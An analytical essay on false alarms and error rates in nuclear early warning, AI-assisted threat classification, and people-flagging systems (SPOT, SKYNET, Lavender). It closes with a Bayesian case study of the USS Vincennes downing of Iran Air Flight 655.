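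In this simplified version of the model, the false alarm rate has little effect on the estimated risk. At six threat assessment conferences in seven years, one country would have had about 32 in the 37 years the model covers, none of which became a missile attack conference. The formula gives the next one a 1 in 34 chance of doing so, and multiplying 0.86 conferences a year by 1/34 and 1/3 gives a yearly risk of 0.84%. With half as many false alarms, the chance becomes 1 in 18 and the yearly risk is still about 0.8%. Fewer alarms mean fewer chances for escalation but also less evidence that officers handle them safely, and the two effects almost cancel.

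Barrett and colleagues found that the uncertainty in their results depended most on decision time, the number of threat assessment conferences, the chance that leaders would launch and the type of missile that appeared to be attacking. In their model, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly kept their submarines far from each other's coasts.

Two of the model's assumptions are especially doubtful. It treats Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones, but if Podvig is right about Soviet practice, much of the risk on the Russian side disappears. It also treats false alarms as independent random events, although one faulty device produced three false alarms in ten days in 1980.

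The absence of an accidental launch does little to narrow the range of possible yearly risks. Going 37 years without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 8%. The chance of 37 years without an accidental launch would be 47% if the risk were 2% a year and 96% if it were 0.1%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, although the two risks differ by a factor of 20.

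### Artificial intelligence in early warning

Machine learning could help most with false alarms that begin in the sensors. Satellites have recorded many fires, reflections and test launches, so a classifier could learn from real examples to tell a rocket from sunlight on a cloud. Machine learning could also help resolve alarms faster. In the model above, halving the average time to resolve an alarm from 3.5 to 1.75 minutes would cut the share left unresolved when leaders have three minutes to decide from about 40% to 16%. Faster resolution would not help if leaders had no time to decide, which is the most likely case in the model for a submarine attack on Russia.

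Nobody has examples of a real nuclear attack, so testers would have to simulate one to estimate the hit rate. A classifier trained mostly on false alarms and tests might learn Petrov's rule that a handful of missiles means an error, and miss a small first strike.

Another objection is that people might struggle to check an AI system's assessment. In June 1980, officers could see that the sensors showed no attack and that the screens disagreed. Podvig asked in a 2023 article what would have happened if they had seen an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of odd numbers. Calling NORAD might not have resolved the doubt if nobody there knew how the system had produced the assessment. A model that combined satellite and radar data into one score could also hide a conflict between them, unless crews could still see each sensor's data separately.

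Better performance could make the remaining false alarms more dangerous. Podvig's 2025 paper lists the low reliability of Soviet equipment among the things that reduced the danger, because operators expected malfunctions and looked for other explanations. Crews would have less reason to doubt a system that was almost always right. In the 2026 fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people similarly made less effort when the AI was confident. If AI eliminated nine in ten of the false alarms that reach a threat assessment conference, and there were one real attack a century, about 1 in 10 of these conferences would be real instead of 1 in 87. Officers would be right to take each one more seriously, but most would still be false.

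Officials often answer such concerns by promising to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as US Secretary of State Antony Blinken did. Podvig considers this insufficient because people already base their decisions on computer-processed information. He thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more than whether the software uses AI. For example, if AI produced a warning three minutes sooner, commanders could use the time to wait for radar confirmation, or they could make the launch decision three minutes earlier and gain no protection from false alarms.

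## Operating records: systems that flag individual people

An official who flags a person as a likely terrorist or fighter may never find out whether the flag was wrong, whereas missile-warning crews usually learn within half an hour whether an alarm was false. This problem affects three systems. The US airport programme SPOT looks for passengers who seem afraid or deceptive. SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) project that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Lavender, according to Israeli intelligence officers, scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Each system relies on a substitute that is easier to observe, because none measures whether someone is about to attack.

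| | SPOT | SKYNET | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | About 650 million airport passengers a year | About 55 million phone users | Most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents |
| What it looks for | Stress, fear or deception | Phone use and travel like a courier's | Membership of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad |
| Source of ground truth | Arrests, false documents, illegal items | Seven known couriers, with random users assumed harmless | Intelligence officers' judgement |
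| Known error rates | About 99% of referrals found nothing serious | False alarm rate of 0.008% to 0.18%, missing half of couriers | About 10% of a checked sample wrong |

### SPOT's validation study

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) introduced SPOT, or Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, at 42 airports in 2007. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013). Two officers watch the security queue and give passengers points for behaviour that is unusual for that time and place. Officers search and talk to passengers whose points reach a threshold, which takes 13 minutes on average. Passengers who reach a higher threshold are also referred to the police.

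TSA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), commissioned a study of whether this worked. DHS's *SPOT Referral Report Validation Study Final Report Volume II* (2011) defines high-risk travellers as people knowingly trying to defeat airport security. The researchers counted a passenger as high-risk if the search turned up a serious prohibited or illegal item, including false documents, or if the police made an arrest. Larry Willis, who managed the study for DHS, told a U.S. House hearing that they used these outcomes because data on terrorism were unavailable.

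Officers at 43 airports searched 71,589 passengers selected at random and 23,265 selected by SPOT. For each high-risk traveller they found, they searched 794 other people in the random group and 86 in the SPOT group. The positive predictive value of a SPOT referral was therefore about 1.1%, compared with 0.13% for a random search. At 13 minutes a search, officers spent about 19 hours searching SPOT referrals for each high-risk traveller they found.

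*Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis* (2011) reports this result by stating that a high-risk traveller is "nine times more likely to be identified" by SPOT than by random screening. That is true when both methods make the same number of searches, but it is easy to mistake for a high hit rate. DHS recorded no more than 99,000 referrals in any year up to 2010, and SPOT airports later handled about 650 million passengers a year. If 1 in 750 was high-risk, as Willis estimated, there were about 870,000 high-risk travellers a year, and SPOT found about 1,100 of them, a hit rate of roughly 1 in 760.

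This estimate combines figures from different years. The officers also did not watch everyone, and TSA did not count how many passengers they assessed. But even if they watched one passenger in ten, they would have picked out only about 1 in 76 of the high-risk travellers they saw. SPOT's false alarm rate was also low, about 1 in 6,600, because the officers referred so few people.

### GAO's criticism and the department's reply

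GAO concluded that the study could not show whether SPOT worked. Officers knew which passengers were in the random group and may have searched them less carefully. At one airport, officers called out numbers that seemed random to them instead of following the protocol. In three summer months, TSA collected 61% of the random sample but only 33% of the SPOT sample, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of traveller.

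Arrests were the least reliable measure. DHS reported that SPOT was about 50 times better than random selection at finding people whom the police then arrested. But passengers chosen by SPOT began the search with enough points for a referral, while randomly chosen passengers began with few or none, and both groups needed the same total before officers called the police. Passengers chosen by SPOT were therefore more likely to meet police who could run a background check and find, for instance, an outstanding warrant that could have gone undetected in a randomly chosen passenger.

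The number of arrests was also small. At the estimated rate of 1 in 10,000, the random group would have included about seven. Sampling error alone means SPOT's true advantage could be anywhere from about 25 to 130 times, before any correction for unequal treatment. However, some airports left passengers they considered low-risk out of the random group, which would have made that group look more dangerous and SPOT's advantage look smaller.

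GAO also reanalysed the data on 41 signs that officers looked for and found that 18 were more common among high-risk passengers on at least one measure, but 20 were more common among passengers who were not high-risk. DHS replied that GAO's methods had introduced errors. The database also contained only people whom officers had already stopped, which can distort the comparison. Suppose a passenger needs either one strong sign or several weak ones to reach the threshold. Those stopped for weak signs will then be less dangerous on average than those stopped for the strong one, even if each weak sign is slightly more common among dangerous people in the whole queue. The results for the 20 signs therefore don't prove that those signs indicate innocence.

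The two agencies also disagreed about earlier research. GAO cited reviews of more than 400 studies in which people who used behaviour to judge whether someone was lying were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. DHS answered that most of these were laboratory studies of trivial lies, while SPOT officers looked for fear and stress in people with much more to lose. It added that officers also listened to what passengers said. GAO replied that some of the studies involved high stakes, such as police interviews with an accused murderer, and that officers spoke to passengers only after selecting them.

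DHS was right that an experiment on trivial lies is weak evidence about a suicide bomber. But its reply weakens the link to intent, because many harmless passengers are afraid of flying or worried about missing a connection, and an officer who correctly detects fear still does not know its cause.

GAO notes that DHS called the study an initial step that was not designed to fully validate behaviour detection. TSA later cut the programme's funding and shortened the list of signs. It cited 178 sources to support the new list, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three provided valid evidence, and that 28 of the 36 remaining signs had none. TSA therefore had no sound basis for relying on those 28 signs, although the finding does not show that they are useless.

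### Criminals as a substitute for terrorists

In 2011 and 2012, officers at 49 airports made about 61,000 passenger referrals. They reported roughly 8,700 of the passengers to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of all referrals. An earlier TSA document, obtained by The Intercept (2015), covers five weeks at one large airport in 2007. About 4% of the passengers referred there were arrested, nearly 90% of them for being in the country illegally. Nothing in the records linked any of them to terrorism.

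People involved in the programme told The Intercept that this was unsurprising, because the checklist drew partly on methods for catching drug smugglers and illegal immigrants. A test that counts catching such people as a success can therefore make the checklist look good at finding terrorists when it has found none. In 2008, the JASON group of scientific advisers made the same objection in a study for the Pentagon.

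Air marshals had passed 50 to 60 SPOT referrals to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but TSA officials told GAO that they rarely, if ever, learned the results. Some of those referrals could have been correct without TSA knowing. TSA also couldn't learn about its misses, since a terrorist who passed through the queue and attacked nobody that day would look like any other passenger.

The SPOT database had no field for race, so auditors could not compare false alarms between groups. Five of 25 randomly selected officers told GAO they had seen colleagues profile passengers. GAO also describes a small study of a similar programme abroad, in which officers questioned people selected for their behaviour more often than people selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the people selected for their behaviour with passengers who looked similar.

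### SKYNET and 55 million phone users

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of classified slides that Edward Snowden leaked, describes a search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts started with about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except possibly Afghanistan. They measured 80 features of each user's calls and travel, then trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees.

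The analysts had only seven known couriers. They trained the software on six of them and a set of random phone users, tested whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this for each courier. They assumed the random users were harmless. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the software flagged 0.18% of these users. When the analysts added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" to the training data, this false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

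Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* applied the first rate to 55 million users and got about 99,000 false alarms. The second rate gives 4,400. The share of flags that would be correct depends on the number of couriers, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew:

| Couriers among 55 million users | Couriers flagged | Flags that are correct, at 0.18% | Flags that are correct, at 0.008% |
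|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

Even at the lower rate, most flags would have been correct only if al-Qaeda's leaders had nearly 9,000 couriers, which seems implausible for a group in hiding.

The error rates are also uncertain. With seven couriers, a measured hit rate of about half is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 90%. If the analysts tested 100,000 harmless users, a false alarm rate of 0.008% means eight false alarms, and the true rate could easily be twice as high or half as high. The extra training data also made the software's ranking slightly worse, placing the known couriers lower on average.

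Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes his objection that there were very few known terrorists with which to train and test the model. He was also concerned that the NSA might have used the same records for both purposes. He did not object to random forests, which he told SC Magazine were a good algorithm.

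According to the slides, the analysts held out each courier in turn, which partly answers the concern about reused records. It is unclear whether they also held out the harmless users. A model can memorise the harmless records it trained on, and would then raise fewer false alarms on them than on new ones. The objection about the number of couriers is harder to answer, because if the seven worked together and behaved alike, finding the seventh from the other six would not show that the software could find couriers from another network.

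Treating random users as harmless probably mattered less, because even if 1,000 of the 55 million were couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about two.

The analysts also ran the software on all 55 million users. Among the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had selected them for surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The result suggests that the scores carried some information, but tasked users were suspects, not confirmed couriers. If some of the phone numbers added to the training data were tasked, the software may also have been identifying people whose data had been used to train it.

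Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, was probably the top-scoring user among those who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he has denied. A reporter who travels to meet militants could have much the same phone and travel records as a courier, so more such data might not distinguish them.

### Whether a SKYNET flag led to a strike

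Privacy International links SKYNET to the 2,500 to 4,000 people whom US drones had killed in Pakistan. But the slides do not mention strikes. They describe preliminary results and say much work remained. A 2016 SC Magazine headline said the algorithm was "probably not" killing thousands of innocent people.

At the higher false alarm rate, the software would have wrongly flagged at least 25 times as many people as the drones killed, so a flag alone can't have been enough for a strike. A flag could still have started an investigation that ended in a strike. The slides are good evidence of how the NSA tested a classifier, but they don't show how many people died because of it.

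If analysts used the flags only to choose whom to investigate, a list that was 99% wrong might have helped them, since 4,400 names are much easier to check than 55 million. The people on the list would still have faced more surveillance.

### The account of Lavender and the Israeli denial

The main public account of Lavender is *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored most people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers checked a random sample of several hundred and judged about 90% of the marks correct. The army then approved wide use of the lists.

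The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it was lawful. The Guardian then reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find new Hamas members who resembled known ones. He said that people made the final decisions. The talk makes the full denial hard to accept. But it was about fighting in 2021, and it doesn't confirm the figures of 37,000 and 90%, which come from anonymous officers.

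In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database of about 47,000 named fighters. In May 2025, it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military said the figures were incorrect. Even if they are right, the figures cannot be used to calculate Lavender's error rate, because many of the dead were bystanders, other strikes did not involve the system, and the database may have left out some fighters.

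### What "90% accurate" means

The officers checked only people the system had marked, so the 90% is a positive predictive value. If it held for all 37,000 marks, about 33,300 were correct and 3,700 were wrong. With a sample of 300, the margin of error would run from roughly 2,500 to 5,200 wrong marks.

Calculating the share of harmless residents the system marked requires the total number of marks and the number of people screened, as well as the sample. If Lavender scored all 2.3 million residents, its false alarm rate was about 0.16%. That is close to SKYNET's 0.18%, but only a small fraction of SKYNET's flags would have been correct. The main reason is the difference in base rates. At least 1.4% of Gaza's residents would have been members, while perhaps one Pakistani phone user in 55,000 was a courier.

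The sample also can't establish the hit rate, because nobody checked the people the system left unmarked. If there were 35,000 members in Gaza, the system found 95% of them. If there were 60,000, it found 56%. Officers could estimate the hit rate by investigating a random sample of unmarked residents. If 10 in 1,000 turned out to be members, there would be about 22,600 unmarked members in the whole population, and the hit rate would be about 60%. SPOT included an attempt at such a check, through random searches, though these were flawed.

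### How errors go uncounted

The 90% also depends on who counts as a member. Abraham's sources said that the definition was sometimes broad enough to include police and civil defence workers, and that the training data included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry. If a fifth of the marks judged correct were of such people, limiting the definition to fighters would lower the positive predictive value from 90% to 72% and raise the number of wrong marks from 3,700 to about 10,400, with no change to the software or its list. Membership is also different from hostile intent, since a member may be at home asleep.

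The officers also told Abraham that the army changed the score needed to mark someone. Checking a sample at one threshold cannot establish the accuracy at a lower one.

Human review could have caught some of these errors, but several officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each mark and mainly checked that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If a fifth of the people wrongly marked were women, the check would remove those 740 and leave 2,960 men, raising the share of correct marks only from 90% to 92%. The military disputes that its analysts worked this way. A longer review might not catch more errors if analysts saw only the evidence the system had already used, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that some would simply accept its answer.

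After a strike, the army could have investigated whether the dead person was a fighter and used any errors it found to improve the next list. Abraham's sources said that it skipped such checks for junior suspects to save time, and sometimes did not know whether the target had been killed at all. Without a check, a wrong label stays in the records, and engineers may even use it as a correct example when they retrain the software.

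### Comparison with unaided selection

Military users can fairly object that these error rates mean little unless they are compared with those of human analysts. An army at war will choose targets with or without software, and tired or frightened analysts make mistakes too. One of Abraham's sources trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Software can also search more records than any team of analysts, and it applies the same threshold to everyone.

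SPOT gives this argument some support, because its officers applied a written checklist very unevenly. Over two years, some made no referrals, while others made up to 26 per 160 hours worked. GAO found that the airport where officers worked explained more of this variation than any other factor it examined, but could not fully account for it. Software would have given the same score to the same recorded behaviour, but it would also have repeated any mistake in the checklist at every airport.

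A tool can also make fewer mistakes per decision but more in total. Suppose analysts working alone would mark 2,000 people and be wrong about 15% of them, or 300 people. A system that marks 37,000 people with a 10% error rate would be wrong about 3,700, more than twelve times as many. It would also find about 20 times as many real members, and a commander may think this justifies the 3,400 additional mistakes. But a commander who cites only the lower error rate leaves out that increase.

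Researchers could test the military's argument by giving two groups of analysts the same past cases, in which later evidence had shown who was a fighter, and letting only one group use the software. The cases would have to include people the software had not flagged, and the evidence about who was a fighter could not include the software's scores. Both groups would also need a realistic amount of time, since analysts who take 20 seconds with the software may do worse than analysts who take an hour without it.

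## Case report: the USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly from take-off, but the crew came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American investigation. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988), draws on the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

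### The attack on USS Stark

The US Navy's previous disaster in the Gulf, the Iraqi missile attack on USS Stark in May 1987 during the Iran-Iraq War, was a miss rather than a false alarm. Commanders then revised the rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that captains "do not have to be shot at before responding". Another order in force in 1988 read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." In September 1987 the United States also warned pilots in the region to listen to the distress frequencies and to identify themselves when a warship challenged them.

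The rules still required positive identification before a ship fired on an aircraft, unless the aircraft attacked or showed hostile intent. A 1986 instruction named suicide attack as the most serious threat and warned that the attacking aircraft would probably behave normally until the last moment. This made intent harder to judge, because a captain who took the warning literally could never rule out an attack on the grounds that an aircraft was behaving like an airliner.

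McClelland suggests that the attack on the Stark made other captains more ready to fire. Fogarty's report gives this some support, because it lists the attack among the main reasons for the decision made aboard the Vincennes.

### Seven minutes on 3 July

That morning an Iranian gunboat fired towards the Vincennes's helicopter. The Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery went after a group of gunboats and opened fire at 10:13 local time. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Airlines shared the Bandar Abbas airfield with the Iranian air force. The table follows Fogarty's reconstruction, with distances from the ship in nautical miles.

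| Time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Radar detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | An operator sees a military IFF reply and reports a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 28 | The ship tells the regional commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | Captain Will Rogers holds his fire, and the warnings continue |
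| 10:23 | 15 | A crew member begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | 12 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | The first missile hits the airliner at 13,500 feet |

Standing orders initially labeled every track that originated in Iran an assumed enemy, regardless of what the aircraft had done. An airliner from Bandar Abbas therefore began its flight with that label, and the crew had to find reasons to change it.

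Rogers first heard of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and equipment fell from the desks in the command centre. When an officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

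The crew also had an airline timetable. A sailor checked it and found no matching flight, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily, flew at about 380 knots in the last minute and transmitted only a civilian IFF code. The crew told Rogers that it was transmitting a military code, speeding up and descending.

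The military IFF code probably came from another aircraft. The operator's console queried transponders at a set distance, which did not change as the track moved. He selected the airliner as it took off and left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so he was still querying the area around Bandar Abbas after the airliner had left it. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. Aegis also queried tracks automatically about once a minute and never received a military reply from Flight 655.

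The reports of descent are harder to explain. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a small text display on a console. Fogarty suggests that the sailor making the reports may have mistaken the distance, which really was falling, for the altitude.

Cox blames a change of track number. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from the frigate USS Sides. The computers reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, and when Rogers asked about 4474, he received that jet's height and speed. Fogarty found that no two aircraft shared the number 4131 and concluded that there was no such mix-up. But someone could still have looked up the old number, and Fogarty's timeline records an operator doing so at 10:22 and seeing a speed of 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots that the crew later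 reported for the airliner.

A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist offered a third explanation, "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced that a familiar scenario is unfolding may unconsciously ignore or distort information that does not fit. The sailor believed that an F-14 was attacking, and he may have perceived a descent because he expected an attacking aircraft to descend. The explanation is plausible, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and nobody can test it on one sailor's memory of half a minute. It could also work together with the other two explanations, since a man who expects a descent is less likely to question a wrong number.

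Other crew members remembered the descent too, though Crowe noted that they may not have reached that belief independently. One recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at a distance of six miles. The airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

An officer also thought that the aircraft turned towards the Montgomery after Rogers ordered the crew to point a targeting radar at the aircraft. According to the tapes, the ship did not assign that radar until after Rogers had turned the firing key, because a less experienced officer had not completed the sequence of button presses. The airliner's course varied by only about ten degrees throughout the flight.

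The crew relied on each other rather than on the machine's data, which were correct, so this was not automation bias. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had a text display directly in front of him, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick look at it would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer later said, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

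### Estimating the prior

Fogarty's findings include several counts that help to estimate how likely an attack was before anyone considered the aircraft's behaviour:

| | Count | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial flights passing through Oman's control centre | At least 1,775 | Week ending 13 July |
| Airline flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas | 10 | 3 July |
| F-14 patrols from Bandar Abbas | 8 | 25 June to 2 July |
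| Challenges by US ships to any aircraft | 150 | 2 June to 2 July |
| Challenges to Iranian military aircraft | 125 | 2 June to 2 July |
| Challenges to airliners | 2 | 2 June to 2 July |

Several of the 10 scheduled flights share a flight number and departure time, so they were probably stages of one journey. That leaves about six airliner take-offs a day, compared with one F-14 patrol.

The record of challenges instead suggests that an unidentified aircraft was probably military, because US ships had challenged about 60 Iranian military aircraft for every airliner. This is an example of the reference-class problem. The ships chose whom to challenge partly from an aircraft's course, height and codes, so a captain who started from the 60-to-1 ratio and then considered the same cues would count them twice. The ratio also measures how many aircraft belonged to Iran's military, not how many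 intended to attack. According to Fogarty, the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping was on 2 February, so none of the 125 challenged aircraft is known to have attacked a ship.

Suppose one F-14 patrol in 100 led to an attack. With six airliners for each patrol, the prior odds on an ordinary day would be 1 attacking F-14 to 600 airliners.

On 18 April 1988, during a much larger battle than the one on 3 July, 11 Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, and one kept approaching the cruiser USS Wainwright despite repeated warnings. If that one meant to attack and six airliners also took off that day, the odds that a departing aircraft was an attacker rather than an airliner were 1 to 6. The right figure for 3 July is probably between these odds and those for a day without fighting. A gun battle was under way and intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend,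 but the crew had no sign that Iranian aircraft were preparing to take off.

### The cues, one by one

Rogers and his officers gave more than a dozen reasons for thinking the aircraft was hostile. The recent F-14 deployment, the weekend warning and the fighting justify raising the prior probability that an aircraft was hostile, but they cannot also count as evidence about this particular track.

The aircraft had come from a military airfield that airlines also used, and it was heading straight for the Vincennes. By the end, the ship was one mile from the centre of the airliner's route, so an airliner and an attacker would both have approached it. The likelihood ratio for the aircraft's course is therefore close to 1.

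Crowe dismissed the aircraft's presence in a commercial corridor because corridors covered more than half the Gulf and an attacker might use one as cover. He was right that it was weak evidence of a civilian flight. Even if attackers chose their routes at random, about half would be in a corridor, so being in one would only halve the odds of an attack. The effect was smaller still because the ship was itself in the corridor. Rogers gave more weight to the aircraft being three or four miles off the centre line, which he considered unusual for an airliner. The corridor extended ten miles on each side of that line, but the ship's screen showed only a single line, so an aircraft well inside the corridor could look off course.

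Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, only 13 minutes before the time F-14 patrols had begun on each of the previous two days. Airliners are often late, so the timing did little to show whether the aircraft was an airliner or an F-14.

Intelligence reports linked the code in the military IFF (identification friend or foe) reply to Iranian F-14s, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could send it. If the reply had certainly come from the tracked aircraft, it would have been nearly conclusive evidence of the aircraft's type. But a single reply that no later query reproduced is much weaker evidence, because an F-14 that replied once should have kept replying.

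Crowe pointed out that an attacker could transmit a civilian IFF code or none at all, and US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use civilian codes. But that does not mean attackers use them as often as airliners do, and the F-4s on 18 April had transmitted nothing. If half of attackers and all airliners used a civilian code, seeing one would halve the odds of an attack.

Flight 655 answered none of the 11 warnings that US ships sent, according to UPI's (1988) report on a separate investigation by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Seven of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner had no equipment to receive, so its silence there could not distinguish it from a fighter. The Navy had told arriving ships in a briefing that on this frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". The other four warnings went out on the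 civilian distress frequency, which Iran Air told its pilots to monitor. The crew may not have been listening so soon after take-off, or may not have realised that "unknown aircraft" meant them. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* adds that ICAO found only one request for identification that was coded for the flight. If the crew missed the first call on the distress frequency because they were not listening, they would have missed the others too, so four unanswered calls are hardly stronger evidence of hostile intent than one.

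The ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft, which made an airliner somewhat more likely. An F-14 can approach with its radar off, but not every attacker would do so, and the Airbus's weather radar was hard for the ship to detect from that angle. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles partly because of the lack of signals.

A speed of 380 knots was normal for an F-14 on patrol and only slightly fast for a climbing Airbus. Altitude was more informative, because an airliner seven minutes out of Bandar Abbas and bound for Dubai should be climbing, and few attackers would climb steadily to 12,000 feet as they closed in. Crowe noted that an aircraft at that altitude could still attack, but Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is harmless.

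The table puts rough numbers on these cues. They are guesses, since nobody has a sample of F-14 attacks on warships to count.

| Cue | Likelihood ratio, as the crew reported it | Likelihood ratio, as Aegis recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Military IFF reply | 10 | 1 |
| Civilian IFF code | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Off the centre line | 2 | 2 |
| No answer to warnings | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No radar signals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
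| Descending and speeding up, or climbing steadily | 20 | 0.2 |
| All cues together | 150 | 0.15 |

With the prior from an ordinary day, the chance of an attack is 20% given the reported cues and about 1 in 4,000 given the recorded ones. With the prior from 18 April, the chances are 96% and 2.4%. Under either prior, the odds of an attack are about 1,000 times higher with the reported cues, and the difference between the reported descent and the recorded climb accounts for a factor of 100.

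The 96% is too high even if the guesses are right, because multiplying the ratios treats the cues as independent. If the IFF reading led the crew to expect a descent, they were likely to report one whatever the aircraft did. If a crew convinced it faced an F-14 would wrongly report a descent one time in five, the report's likelihood ratio could be no more than 5, and the chance of an attack would be at most 86%. The comparison also leaves out F-14s on harmless patrols, which would send the same military code as an attacker.

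### Whether the captain acted reasonably

Fogarty concluded that Rogers acted prudently on the information he had and that no one in the Navy had been negligent. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. Both conclusions can be true, because a captain in a gun battle who believed every report could put the chance of an attack above 80%, but would have had good reason to doubt that the plane was attacking if he had read the altitude himself.

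Crowe went further and argued that the errors were not critical, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also thought the reports of descent were unlikely to have been decisive. Crist disagreed and wrote that the last report "may have been pivotal". On the rough numbers above, with the 18 April prior, removing the military IFF reply lowers the chance of an attack from 96% to 71%, while replacing the descent with a climb lowers it to 20%. However, before those last reports reached him, Rogers had told his commander that he would fire at 20 miles, so it is unclear what he would have done without them.

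Crowe's argument also implies that Rogers should have fired even on what Aegis recorded, when the probability that the aircraft was hostile was about 2.4%. That makes sense only if losing a ship is at least 40 times as bad as killing 290 people on an airliner. Crowe did not state such a ratio, and many people would reject it.

Other officers on the scene interpreted the evidence differently. Cox writes that Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, saw the aircraft climbing with no sign of an F-14's radar. He had his ship's missile radar pointed at the aircraft, which should have alarmed a fighter pilot, but it did not react. Carlson decided that it was an airliner, but he assumed that the Vincennes had better information and did not pass on his assessment. Fogarty's account of his reasoning is slightly different. It says Carlson judged the aircraft no threat partly because F-14s had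 little ability to attack ships, a reason that would apply even if it was a fighter. Two of Carlson's crew had identified it as a regular passenger flight.

Carlson's judgement shows that a crew with a less advanced radar could reach the right answer in the same few minutes. He might have judged the aircraft differently in Rogers's place, because his own ship was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

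According to Cox, some captains made the harsher criticism that Rogers's own aggressiveness had put the Vincennes in the battle. He had taken the ship 50 miles from its assigned station, and after a superior countermanded the move, he turned back when the helicopter reported fire. Cox thinks the gunboat's short burst was probably a warning. The Vincennes then entered Iranian waters. The Navy at first withheld this fact, and Crowe initially got it wrong in public. If the critics are right, Rogers's decisions helped create both the high prior and the time pressure that his defenders cite.

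Iran asked ICAO's governing council to condemn the United States. In a 1989 resolution, reproduced in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), the council instead deplored the accidental destruction of Flight 655 after "errors in identification of the aircraft". It did not blame the crew or the ship's systems for those errors.

### Changes to displays, training and orders

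Fogarty recommended that the Navy let crews show altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF query follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate vital information from the rest. Each change would remove a specific source of error that could mislead even a calm crew.

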